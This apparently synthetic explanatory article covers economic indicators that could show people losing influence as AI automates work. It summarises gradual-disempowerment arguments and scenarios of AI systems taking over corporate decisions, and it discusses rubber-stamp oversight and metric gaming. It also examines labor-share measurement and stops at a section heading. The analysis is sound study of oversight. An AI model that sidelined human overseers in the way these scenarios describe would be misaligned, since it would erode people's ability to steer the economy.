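# Economic indicators of human influence under AI automation

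## What human influence over the economy means and which indicators have been proposed

Human influence over an economy is people's practical ability to command resources and to change what the economy produces and for whom. Economists have no single measure of it, but wages, profits, household spending and wealth could stand in for one as long as people did the work, bought the products and ran the firms. AI systems are now taking over parts of all three, and some researchers have proposed indicators that would show whether people are losing influence.

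The usual statistics could look healthy while people lose influence over the economy. Suppose a country's output doubles over twenty years, but total pay stays the same because AI systems do so much of the new work. If pay made up 60 percent of income at the start, it makes up 30 percent at the end. Output and output per hour have risen, and the average paycheck is no smaller. Household incomes may also have risen, through dividends or government transfers. Meanwhile, firms may have stopped needing most people, and AI systems may do most of the buying and managing. Only the labor share, the percentage of income that people receive for work, looks worrying, and it can fall for reasons that have little to do with people's influence.

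### How people could lose their say

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) argues that humans could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without a sudden takeover, without anyone planning it, and without any AI system seeking power.

The economic part starts from the reasons an economy serves people. Firms need workers, so they have to pay them, and workers can quit or strike. Firms need customers, so they make things that people will pay for. People also own the firms, directly or through funds, and can replace the managers or take their money elsewhere. AI could displace people as workers, consumers and owners. A worker could lose a job to a system that does it more cheaply. A consumer might let an AI agent do the shopping, or firms might come to sell mostly to other automated firms, so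 that their revenue depends less on what households want. An owner could keep the shares but leave the decisions to AI systems that make better ones. The roles also depend on each other. Most people get their spending money and savings from wages, so someone who no longer works has less to spend and invest.

*Gradual disempowerment*, an introduction to the subject from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes how competition could weaken human control of businesses. In its scenario, the first firms to adopt AI do well, so their rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems, and the share price plummets because the systems had the better strategy. The board keeps all its legal rights but has learned that using them to overrule the systems is very expensive.

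*Position*, a later conference version of the argument, distinguishes explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from institutions' implicit tendency to follow human preferences because they need people to function. Replacing people with AI weakens both. AI may also worsen the ways markets already fail people, since it would optimize harder for the same wrong result.

The argument allows for two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off in absolute terms but control a shrinking share of economic decisions and resources. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer reliably meet even their basic needs, although total output may be high. Figures on consumption or poverty would show absolute disempowerment, though perhaps late, but would not show relative disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly allow that people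 could permanently lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction while remaining materially prosperous.

Relative disempowerment could turn into absolute disempowerment. In an online exchange about the 2025 paper, one participant argues that a pensioner who loses their pension might starve, while someone who loses their savings but can still work would not. People who live entirely on assets or transfers have no wage to fall back on if an owner, a court or a government stops honoring their claims.

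### Income, spending, ownership and control

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year for final use. Counted as spending, it is

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M),

that is, household consumption, investment, government purchases, and exports less imports. Counted as income, it is pay for work, plus what goes to the owners of assets, plus taxes on production less subsidies. (Self-employed people earn a mixture of the two kinds of income, which causes trouble later.) The two totals match in principle because whatever someone spends on a final product becomes somebody's income. A $100 subscription to a domestic service appears once as consumption and again as, say, $40 of pay, $50 of profit, interest and rent, and $10 of sales tax, spread over the seller and its suppliers. What firms buy from one another as inputs drops out of the spending count, to avoid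 counting it twice, so a great deal of trade between automated firms would leave little trace in it.

The labor share of income includes benefits and an estimate of self-employed people's labor income. The capital share is the rest, which goes to owners of assets as profit, interest and rent. Neither share records AI separately. When a firm pays for an AI service, the money becomes revenue for the AI company and goes to its employees, suppliers and owners, like any other revenue.

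Labor productivity is output per hour of work, and a simple identity ties it to the labor share:

labor share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ output = hourly pay ÷ output per hour.

The share therefore falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity, even if pay is growing. With pay rising 1 percent a year and productivity 3 percent, a labor share of 60 percent drops to about 49 percent in ten years, and every one of those years brings a raise. Whether that counts as a loss of influence or as ordinary productivity growth with a skewed payout is not something the identity can settle. (The next section sets up five imagined economies for exactly this purpose.)

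Researchers can also use the same series to look for explosive, AI-driven growth. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rates twelve indicators for signs of it. Seven are neutral, including growth in output and in labor productivity, and three show mild evidence. The two that show strong evidence are the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets. The Lab includes the capital share because it should approach 100 percent if production shifts from human labor to machines. But the Lab's rating rule compares recent values with the fitted level for 2010, so an indicator can earn the top rating by continuing an old upward trend. Such a rating is weak evidence about AI, and the tracker was not meant to establish who makes which decisions.

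Earning, spending, owning and controlling are easy to confuse because they usually go together. But a retiree spends without earning, and a saver in a pension fund owns shares with almost no say in what the companies do. A hired chief executive may run a company and own hardly any of it. National statistics cover earning and spending well and owning less well, and they have no series for control.

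Much of the dispute over the economic argument is about that gap. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author calls very rough, accepts that people will stop earning wages but denies that humanity as a whole will then lose economic power. Some people will still own capital, and capable AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition from quickly copied systems may push those wages down to subsistence, and governments could tax them at more than half. The author expects economic power to concentrate among a few people, and considers this bad but different from humanity as a whole losing it.

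The co-author's comment in *Also very rough response* replies that an institution can collect income in people's names while giving them very little say in how it does so or where the money goes. It gives the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which descends from customs collectors of about the thirteenth century. The authority is still named for the monarch, who once had a lot of say over the duties and could use the revenue.

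The critic is right that people as a group can keep a constant share of income while nearly all of them lose theirs, and *Gradual Disempowerment* underplays this. For someone who owns almost nothing, it may matter little whether power went to AI systems or to a few hundred shareholders. But the difference matters a great deal for measurement, because an indicator that adds all humans together would show no change if the power went to the shareholders.

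### The metrics on the table

In section 6.2 of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues list what they would like someone to track in the economy:

- the labor share of GDP, the only item for which long official series exist;
- AI's share of GDP, as a category of its own apart from labor and capital, which would need a rule for dividing income between an AI system, the chips it runs on and the company that owns both;
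- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, which depends on what is "major" and on whether a recommendation that a manager signs counts as the manager's decision;
- the scale of unsupervised AI spending, where supervision could mean approving each purchase or setting a budget once a year;
- patterns of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centric industries, with the line between the two still to draw.

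The paper names the metrics without defining or testing them, and it does not discuss the complications in that list. It also does not explain how to distinguish AI that helpfully augments people from AI that displaces their influence. Without that distinction, a rise in most of these metrics has no clear meaning.

Other proposals are more exact or easier to fill with data, at a price. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the human fraction of all labor income, counting the work of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as labor:

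P = w_h L_h ÷ (w_h L_h + w_AGI L_AGI),

where w is the wage and L the amount of labor for humans (h) and for AGI. P is 1 when people do all the work and 0 when machines do. It is also 0 when machines do all the work and every citizen owns an equal part of them, so it measures people's power as workers and leaves their power as owners out. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) goes for figures that statistical bodies and other institutions already publish: AI investment, AI adoption by firms, robots, energy demand from computing, and the movement of workers between jobs. It claims no causal effect on GDP, employment, productivity or inequality. Such figures show how far AI has spread, and a firm full of AI may have more capable people in charge of it than before.

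*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short forum post, objects to many of the proposed metrics on the grounds that if everyone uses AI to write all their code, they have not necessarily lost anything important, and many would call it a gain. The post suggests adding interviews with the people involved, asking whether they can predict what a system will do, and testing whether they rubber-stamp its output. To test for rubber-stamping, an examiner inserts cases that an overseer should flag and counts how many the overseer approves.

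That test would make the metric on corporate decisions much more informative. Suppose AI drafts nine in ten decisions at two companies. Managers at one catch most of the planted errors and send the drafts back, while managers at the other approve everything. The raw fraction is the same for both. A commenter on the post warns that planted errors will mostly resemble failures someone already expects, and that an overseer may spot a problem but stay quiet for fear of liability. Sienicki and Sienicki would also check whether people could undo the arrangement. They argue that delegation alone does not amount to permanent disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the terms.

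### Two objections to the concept

People may not need control over AI systems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People could have that ability without directing the AI systems around them, as long as they still get the things they care about, such as food, shelter, company and decent products. On this view, counting AI-made decisions or AI-directed purchases does not measure whether people have control.

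The definition answers much of this objection. Chin and colleagues exclude goals that will be met whatever one does, such as the sun rising. A population that automated firms feed and house regardless of what it asks for would be comfortable but, by this standard, would not control its food and housing. The objection therefore does not refute relative disempowerment, because the test is whether the economy would produce something different if people wanted something different.

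Chin and colleagues also hold that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. Their example is Klarna, a payments company that reported that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer-service agents and handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Service then worsened in unusual cases, and the company went back to hiring. Klarna had removed some of its own capacity to cope, but the early figures looked like a productivity gain. For humanity as a whole, they expect the loss of control to build up from many local delegations, often sensible ones, until it affects people's ability to set goals as well as to reach them. Measures of AI's share of activity therefore need a companion measure of whether people can still change the result.

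Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, disputes the story that connects the steps in gradual scenarios. He finds that these scenarios extrapolate technical and economic trends, use only feedback that makes things worse, and show people looking on while they lose their place. As examples of resistance, he points to the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811–1812, the Swing Riots of the 1830s and the Hollywood writers' fight over AI in 2023. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge too much for human influence to decline uniformly. The example of the king also supports his argument. A participant in the online exchange objects that English kings did not lose power quietly, since Charles I was beheaded first.

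A second reply from the paper's side in that exchange describes one possible mechanism, in which people with power accept a century of wealth in return for letting their AI take over afterwards, and this presses rivals to accept similar deals. The reply adds that those who might cooperate to stop the slide have no obviously right way to split the gains. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes short-sighted policy as another mechanism. These are still sketches, with no estimates of how strong the pressure would be. On the other side, Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived. Those workers could at least threaten to stop production, but a workforce that nobody needs may not have that threat (discussed in a later section).

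His criticism seems right about the forecast but is much weaker against the concept, because loss of influence can be well defined and measurable even if people end up preventing it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is hopeful for a similar reason, which is that a slow process gives people time to understand it and respond. But they would have to notice it first, and it is not obvious what would prompt them to look in the economy of the opening example, where output has doubled and paychecks are intact.

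## How to tell loss of human influence from ordinary productivity growth

A falling labor share is consistent with gradual disempowerment, but also with ordinary productivity growth, such as when firms buy better machines. An indicator is evidence that people are losing influence only if its reading is more likely when they are losing it than when they are not.

### The test

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

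likelihood ratio = P(reading | people are losing influence) ÷ P(reading | people are not losing influence),

where P(A | B) means the probability of A if B is true. Multiplying the odds that someone gave the loss beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should hold after seeing the reading.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the labor share would fall with probability 0.9 if people were losing influence and 0.6 under ordinary automation. A fall is then 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if people are losing influence. Someone who had put the chance of lost influence at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent. The change is small because ordinary automation would probably have lowered the labor share too. If ordinary automation lowered it with probability only 0.1, the ratio would be 9, and the same fall would raise the estimate from 10 percent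 to 50.

A labor share that stayed put would be more informative. On the original numbers its ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, which cuts 10 percent to under 3. (This assumes that the share would have moved by now, which is a big assumption.)

Adding more indicators helps less than it seems to. Three independent readings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a probability of 10 percent to about 27 percent, but economic indicators are rarely independent. The labor share and the capital share add up to 100 percent, so the second adds no information once the first is known. AI investment, AI adoption and data-center electricity use all rise when firms buy more AI.

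Nobody has estimated these probabilities from data, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since there are no past economies in which AI displaced people. Writing them down still helps people see what they disagree about. Most of the argument over the labor share is about the 0.6 probability.

### Five imagined economies

People could keep their influence in an economy where most of them work, or in one where hardly anyone works but everyone owns part of the machines. An indicator may have very different values in the two, so the test needs more specific alternatives. The five cases below are thought experiments, not forecasts.

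1. **Ordinary productivity growth.** Output per hour rises, and people still earn, own, spend and decide.
2. **Broad ownership.** AI does nearly all the work, and ownership and control are spread among many people.
3. **Narrow ownership.** AI does nearly all the work, and a few people own and control the capital.
4. **Paper ownership.** People own capital in law, but AI systems make the decisions and the owners cannot in practice change the outcome.
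5. **AI ownership.** AI systems, or firms with no human owner, hold a growing part of capital.

The labor share would be close to zero under both broad and narrow ownership, although most people would have influence under broad ownership and hardly any under narrow ownership. Paper ownership is harder to spot because a register of shareholders could look the same as under broad ownership, with millions of names on it. AI ownership would show up in a register if someone kept one that recorded it, and it could begin while most people still had jobs. Real economies could also mix these cases, for instance with an ordinary labor market alongside a few large firms whose owners can no longer steer them.

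People disagree about whether narrow ownership counts as human disempowerment or is just the rule of some people over others. *human empowerment in an ai society*, a forum essay, counts the concentration of power among a few actors as one way people lose influence. *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* expects disempowerment to begin with people acting for their own local reasons. Its example is the AI industry's economic interests turning into political ones, without any need for an AI lobbyist. On that view, narrow ownership may be a stage toward something worse. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, as described earlier, treats narrow ownership as a bad outcome, but a different kind from disempowerment.

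Whether an indicator is useful can depend on how loss of influence is defined. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the probability of a rise in ownership concentration is 0.3 in cases 1 and 2, 0.9 under narrow ownership, and 0.5 in cases 4 and 5, with all five cases equally likely beforehand. If narrow ownership counts as a loss of influence, a rise is about 2.1 times as likely with a loss as without one (0.63 ÷ 0.3). If only paper ownership and AI ownership count, a rise is equally likely either way (0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1), so the indicator can't help tell them apart. Both definitions are reasonable, but anyone who publishes an indicator has to pick one.

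### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The closest precedent for this kind of exercise is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), which concerns growth rather than human influence. It asks whether information technology was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit, and which statistics would show this coming. A revision (Nordhaus 2017) replaced two of the six supply-side tests, and the journal version is Nordhaus (2021).

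His model has two inputs, labor and "information capital", which improves quickly. Output grows at the rate

g(Y) = α × [g(A) + g(K)] + (1 − α) × g(L),

where g is a growth rate, Y is output, A is the efficiency of capital, K its quantity and L labor. Under perfect competition α equals the capital share. Suppose efficiency improves by 10 percent a year, the quantity of capital grows by 5 percent and labor does not grow. With a capital share of 40 percent, output grows by 6 percent a year. With a share of 80 percent, it grows by 12.

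Whether the capital share rises as capital improves depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can replace labor. If the elasticity is above 1, production shifts toward capital, the capital share approaches 100 percent, and growth keeps accelerating because some output is invested in new capital. If it is below 1, labor remains the bottleneck, so the capital share shrinks and growth per person gradually stops. In one simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth rises sharply after about 70 years.

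The table gives the six tests in the revised version, what Nordhaus found in United States data up to about 2015, and how the Stanford tracker treated the same tests in July 2026.

| Test | Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford tracker, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labor | Above 1 | Ambiguous: near 1 and hard to tell from it | Dropped: estimates are hard to keep timely and consistent |
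| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Neutral |
| Capital share of income | Rising | Positive: up nearly 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Strong evidence |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising faster and faster | Negative: falling slowly | Dropped: theory does not settle the direction |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising toward 100% | Positive: rising slowly | One series strong, two mild |
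| Productivity growth that statistics miss | Fast growth in industries outside information technology | Negative: no broad sign of it | Dropped: no regularly updated estimates |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". Even the two results that favored a singularity were weak. He defined the singularity as growth above 20 percent a year, which in his simulation arrives when the capital share passes 80 percent. If the trend since 2000 continued, the United States would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate. Software was 1.6 percent of private fixed assets in 2012, and the share of computers and other information equipment had fallen since 1990. Nordhaus also said he had no good explanation for the rising capital share, which may be partly due to housing and measurement errors.

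The Stanford Digital Economy Lab still sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. In its July edition, the Lab moved real interest rates from neutral to mild evidence, so six of the twelve indicators are now neutral, four are mild and two are strong. The Lab has also added a measure of how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to capital rather than labor, traced back through the whole supply chain. At 100 percent, machines could make more machines with no paid human work at any stage. The measure is flat or slightly falling for electronics, and the highest figure for any sector is lower than it was earlier in the century.

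The Lab dropped the capital–output ratio because automation could push it up at first and down later. Some kinds of capital might accumulate before automation raises output much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each unit of capital would produce more and more, which would lower it. Anyone proposing a measure of human influence should check whether it could also reverse direction as automation progresses.

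In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant agrees that the results of Nordhaus's tests count against a singularity soon, but the thread also includes the complaint that they rest on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a model with strong assumptions. The complaint seems fair, because if growth takes off only once AI can improve itself, every series Nordhaus used may look unremarkable until then.

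### Why explosive growth is a different question

People could keep their influence in Nordhaus's singularity. By year 80 of his simulation, wages grow by 200 percent a year, although capital receives nearly all the income. In his words, workers "would be well-paid but would control a vanishing part of national output". Capital income would still reach people as long as they own the corporations or governments tax those corporations. In his account, who would get most of it depends on politics, tax and benefit systems, and family savings. His results are compatible with either broad or narrow ownership.

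People could also lose influence without unusual economic growth. For example, AI systems could take over the decisions in large companies while the economy grows by 2 percent a year. All six tests would give much the same results as if this hadn't happened, because none of them measures who owns the capital or who can overrule whom.

Growth tests can provide useful evidence against ordinary productivity growth, but they may not distinguish between the other four cases. Suppose ordinary productivity growth has a 60 percent chance and each of the other cases has 10 percent. If a sharp rise in the capital share is three times as probable in each of those four cases as under ordinary growth, observing one lowers the probability of ordinary growth to 33 percent and raises each of the others to about 17 percent. The combined probability of paper ownership and AI ownership rises from 20 to 33 percent.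 But broad ownership is still exactly as likely as paper ownership, though the two differ in almost everything that matters here.

Nordhaus expected the displacement of workers to "flash warning signals" early enough for people to think about how to organize the resulting society. The signals he had in mind would show that wages were becoming a small part of the economy, but not that owners were losing control of their firms.

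### Collecting indicators

*Tracking AI Influence* is a recent public dashboard about gradual disempowerment. It gathers indicators of AI's influence in economic, cultural and social systems and shows them alongside recent news. The project's stated concern, rightly, is a society that works efficiently but no longer for human ends. But like any measure of AI's share of activity, the dashboard needs to be paired with a measure of what people can still change. A news feed cannot provide that measure, because journalists have little reason to report routine cases of managers overruling an AI system.

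*The Agentic Economy* (by Davit Gondauri and Mikheil Batiashvili) interprets its figures more cautiously. Its starting figures include $252.3 billion of corporate AI investment in 2024. It compares the number of industrial robots in operation with the number installed each year, and it keeps surveys of AI adoption separate because they cover different populations and use different definitions. It also distinguishes three levels of AI use, in which a firm uses AI for one function, builds it into regular work under human direction, or delegates the preparation, execution or checking of decisions to it. Adoption surveys mostly capture the first level.

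Gondauri and Batiashvili acknowledge that they do not directly measure delegation to AI agents. They also do not measure people's capacity to override the systems, because nobody publishes the necessary worldwide data. Those two measures would help separate the five cases. The indicators they do use, investment, robots and electricity use, could all rise in any of the five, so their combined likelihood ratio for lost influence is probably not far above 1.

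### Lag, thresholds, gaming and weights

*The Agentic Economy* draws on earlier research to explain why productivity may be weak at first after a major technology arrives. Firms have to redesign their processes and retrain people before they see gains. Losses of human influence could be just as slow to appear. In a June 2026 announcement, Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, warned against relying on "anecdotes or lagging indicators" (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2026). Yet in its growth tracker, the Lab deliberately favors direct economic effects over leading indicators, which it considers more speculative. Both positions make sense, because AI adoption moves early but would rise in nearly every scenario, while the capital share is harder to dismiss but may move late.

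Lag weakens reassuring evidence the most. In the first example, a stable labor share cut the probability of lost influence from 10 percent to under 3 percent, assuming a 0.9 chance that the share would have fallen by now under disempowerment. If lag reduces that chance to 0.65, a stable share cuts the probability only to about 9 percent.

**Thresholds.** Nordhaus could name a danger level for the capital share because his model produced one. No comparable model gives the level of agent-directed spending at which households lose meaningful influence. The forum post *I started with a workplace question* lists thresholds among the things researchers still have to develop, along with measures of how often AI shapes important decisions and how much influence people retain.

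The Stanford Lab avoids this problem by rating how unusual a reading is against the 2010 level. A reading at or above the 80th percentile of a simulated range counts as mild evidence, and one at or above the 95th as strong. An unusual reading is not necessarily dangerous, and even if nothing had changed since 2010, two or three of the twelve indicators should reach at least the mild rating by chance. The cutoffs also make small movements look important. The Lab described real interest rates as elevated but within the historical range both in an earlier edition of the tracker and in July, yet their rating changed.

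**Gaming.** A statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control, a problem economists call Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a government requires people to approve 90 percent of major corporate decisions. A company could hire three clerks to approve everything, or split each large decision into small ones that do not count as major. Gondauri and Batiashvili argue that a nominal approver does not provide enough oversight, because people also need to be able to contest and stop what a system does. Gaming makes a healthy reading more likely when people are losing influence, so the reading is no longer reassuring. Planted errors, described in the previous section, are harder to game as long as the approvers cannot recognize them.

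The weights in a single index can determine whether it shows improvement or decline. Suppose one score tracks firms' use of AI and another tracks how rarely people manage to overturn AI decisions, both on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse. The first rises from 30 to 60, and the second falls from 50 to 30. If AI use gets 70 percent of the weight, the index worsens from 36 to 51, but if it gets 30 percent, the index improves from 44 to 39. The index worsens whenever AI use gets more than 40 percent of the weight, and whether the right weight is above or below that can't be determined from data.

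*The Agentic Economy* reports its indicators separately because one aggregate could hide the differences between them. This also avoids having to weight them. Counting how many indicators point the same way does not, because a count gives each indicator equal weight. In the Stanford tracker, such a count would include information capital three times, the overall capital share once, and ownership not at all.

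## How the labor share is measured and why it has fallen

The US labor share has been falling for decades, and most of the fall came before AI systems could do much office work. Statisticians have to make several choices to compute it, some of which change the trend as well as the level.

### The official US formula

The official US figure comes out every quarter in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) and covers nonfarm businesses:

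labor share = (employees' compensation + estimated pay of the self-employed) ÷ value of output.

Compensation includes wages, benefits and the payroll taxes that employers pay. The national accounts, which supply the data, also count gains from many employee stock options when employees exercise them. An engineer's gains from an AI company's stock options can therefore raise the labor share.

Self-employed people don't report how much of their income is pay for work and how much is a return on their tools, vehicles or premises. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that they earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector. If those employees cost $40 an hour, the Bureau counts $80,000 of labor income for a plumber who works 2,000 hours for herself, even if her business made only $60,000 that year.

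Output is gross domestic product (GDP) minus what government, nonprofit institutions, households and farms produce. The exclusions include the rent that homeowners notionally pay themselves. The remainder was about 76 percent of GDP in 2025. The Bureau does not subtract depreciation, the wear and obsolescence of buildings, machines and software.

The labor share also equals unit labor costs (compensation per unit of output) divided by the price of that output, so it can fall when firms raise prices faster than unit labor costs rise.

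### Definitions that change the answer

Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, goes through the alternatives. His figures for 2019 show how much the level depends on them. GDP was about $21.5 trillion and employees received $11.4 trillion of it. Taxes on production, less subsidies, took $1.5 trillion, the self-employed earned $1.6 trillion, and depreciation came to $3.5 trillion. Dividing employees' compensation by different versions of income gives:

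| Income in the denominator | Employees' share, 2019 |
|---|---|
| All of GDP | 53% |
| GDP without taxes on production | 57% |
| GDP without those taxes or self-employment income | 62% |
| GDP without those taxes, self-employment income or depreciation | 76% |

News reports often use a measure close to the 53 percent version. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) put employees' wages and benefits at 51.4 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2025, down from 58 percent in 1980. Corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 percent over the same period, a gain about two-thirds as large as the fall in employees' share.

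Versions of the labor share differ in trend as well as level, so the choice between them matters. Karabarbounis compares six US measures and fits trends to them in several ways. The table gives his estimates in percentage points. The last column is the median of his four trend estimates for the whole period.

| Measure | 1946–1970, per decade | 1971–1995, per decade | 1996–2022, per decade | 1946–2022, total |
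|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, self-employed income split like other income | −0.2 | −1.6 | −1.8 | −6.5 |
| Whole economy, self-employed paid like employees | −0.9 | −1.1 | −2.3 | −9.3 |
| Without housing | +0.3 | −1.0 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Without government | −1.3 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −8.4 |
| With an estimated return on government assets | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −5.1 |
| Corporations only | −0.1 | −0.1 | −3.3 | −7.2 |

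The first two measures differ only in how they treat the self-employed, but one falls by 9.3 points and the other by 6.5, so nearly a third of the larger fall depends on that assumption. The measure that falls more closely tracks the Bureau's. Karabarbounis prefers the other because he sees no reason why the technology of driving a taxi should change when the driver is self-employed, whereas people may accept lower pay to be their own boss.

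Measuring the labor share of corporations alone avoids the problem of dividing proprietors' income between labor and capital, because the national accounts don't count corporate owners as proprietors. This measure hardly changed for fifty years after the Second World War, then fell faster than any of the others. But corporations produce only 50 to 60 percent of GDP, and tax rules can affect whether a business owner reports income as pay or as profit.

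Nearly all the income from housing goes to capital, so a growing housing sector lowers the labor share of the whole economy. Without housing, the postwar fall is 4.5 points instead of 6.5. Rognlie (2015) pointed out that estimates of the rent homeowners notionally pay themselves may also contain large errors. But housing does not explain the recent decline, because the share has fallen slightly faster without it since 1996. Nor does it explain the Bureau's record lows, since the Bureau leaves out owner-occupied homes.

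Software and computers lose their value much faster than buildings. As firms buy more of them, depreciation takes up more of gross output and the gross labor share tends to fall. Suppose a firm produces $100 of output, pays workers $60 and loses $10 to depreciation. Labor gets 60 percent of gross output and 67 percent of net output, which is gross output minus depreciation. If depreciation rises to $15 and pay falls to $57, the gross share falls three percentage points while the net share stays at 67 percent.

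Karabarbounis prefers the gross share, partly because statistical agencies may estimate depreciation incorrectly. That is a good reason when studying production, but the net share seems at least as relevant to human influence, because money used to replace worn-out servers can't be spent on anything else. A boom in data centers full of short-lived chips could lower the gross share without making the data centers' owners any richer.

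Counting software and research as investment lowers the measured labor share, even if nobody's pay changes. For example, a company with $100 of output pays its staff $60, including $10 to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If statisticians treat the programmers' pay as a running cost, the labor share is 60 percent. If they treat the software as a $10 investment, output rises to $110, the extra $10 counts as capital income, and the labor share falls to 54.5 percent. This effect grows as firms spend more on software and research, and it would apply to the cost of training an AI model if statisticians count that as investment too.

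US national accounts now treat spending on software and research as investment. Karabarbounis defends this, arguing that software and research bring their owners income in later years, but other economists, including Koh and colleagues (2020), disagree. Karabarbounis also doubts that measurement could explain a decline in the labor share across so many countries. That argument works against explanations specific to one country's accounts, but it is weaker against the treatment of software and research, because most countries follow the same international accounting manual, and a change in the manual can lower the measured share in all of them.

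### The series and its revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' labor share series begins in 1947. The share was 66.2 percent in the last quarter of 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to the chart in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent, which the Bureau called the lowest level on record.

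That looks like a mistake, because a lower figure had already been published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put the second-quarter labor share at 52.9 percent in August, then lowered it to 52.8 percent in its September release. A week after the November release, Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) still gave 52.8 percent as the record low.

By then the second-quarter figure had changed. The November release used the annual update of the national accounts, which revised pay and output back to 2021. It turned out that hourly compensation had grown by 4.9 percent over the year to the second quarter, and not by 3.7 percent as the September release had it. The November text doesn't give a new second-quarter labor share, but its tables contain enough to work one out. Unit labor costs stood at 124.6 and output prices at 132.0 in the second quarter, on indexes where 2017 is 100. In the third quarter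 they were 124.4 and 132.7. Hence

second-quarter share = 53.0 × (124.6 ÷ 132.0) ÷ (124.4 ÷ 132.7) ≈ 53.4 percent.

The third quarter was therefore about 0.4 points lower than the second, and the record is genuine on the revised data.

The same calculation works for earlier quarters. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published a labor share of 53.8 percent for the end of 2025. Its first figure for the start of 2026 was 54.1 percent, as Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported at the time. The bureau lowered that figure to 53.7 percent in June.

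| Quarter | First estimate | Last estimate before November 2026, where different | On November 2026 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 53.8% | | about 54.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 54.1% | 53.7% | about 54.0% |
| Q2 2026 | 52.9% | 52.8% | about 53.4% |
| Q3 2026 | 53.0% | | 53.0% |

The Bureau revised its estimate of growth in unit labor costs for the last quarter of 2025 even more. Its first estimate was an annual rate of 2.8 percent. Quartz (2026) reported a cut from 4.6 to 2.1 percent in June, and the November figure is 4.7 percent.

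In the November data, the labor share fell by about 0.9 points between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. Most revisions in the table are 0.3 to 0.6 points, so the fall is only somewhat larger than a typical revision. The 2025 average was only about 0.3 points below the 2024 average, a difference that a routine revision could erase. The share also fell by about 0.9 points between the first and third quarters of 2025 and then rose slightly, so a fall of that size within a year is not unusual.

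### Explanations of the long decline

The decline is too widespread for a purely American explanation. Karabarbounis finds that the labor share fell in 13 of the 16 largest economies, all except Brazil, Russia and the United Kingdom. Among the 27 countries with data from 1980 to 2019, the median decline is 6.7 percentage points. Among the 57 countries with data from 1995 to 2019, the median decline is 2.5 points, although the share rose by about a point or more in a quarter of them.

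He organizes the possible causes with a model of a firm that maximizes its profit:

labor share = [1 ÷ (μ × θ)] × [1 − α^σ × (A ÷ (μ × R))^(σ − 1)].

Here μ is the product's price divided by the cost of making one more unit, and θ is the revenue an extra worker brings in divided by the wage. Both are 1 under perfect competition. α is the weight of capital in production, A is the efficiency of capital, R is the cost of using it, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. Each of the economic explanations below involves a change in one or more of these numbers.

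#### Automation and cheaper capital

Automation lets capital do tasks that only people could do before, which raises α and lowers the labor share whatever the elasticity is. Cheaper equipment lowers R, which reduces the labor share only if the elasticity is above 1. Equipment did get cheaper. Quality-adjusted US prices of computers and electronics fell 52 percent from 2001 to 2021, while food prices rose 59 percent and education prices rose 75 percent.

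The dispute is about the elasticity. Most earlier studies put it below 1, but some recent ones put it above. Karabarbounis favors the higher estimates, because studies of individual workplaces miss substitution between firms. He imagines two firms that cannot substitute capital for labor at all, one of which uses only workers and the other only machines. If the machines improve and customers switch to the second firm, the labor share of the whole industry falls anyway. (The next section covers what this implies for future automation.)

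Karabarbounis thinks technology is the most plausible cause overall, but he says there is no strong consensus among economists. The efficiency of capital is almost impossible to measure separately, so an explanation based on it can fit nearly any data. Technological explanations based on equipment prices or robot adoption are easier to prove wrong.

#### Market power and superstar firms

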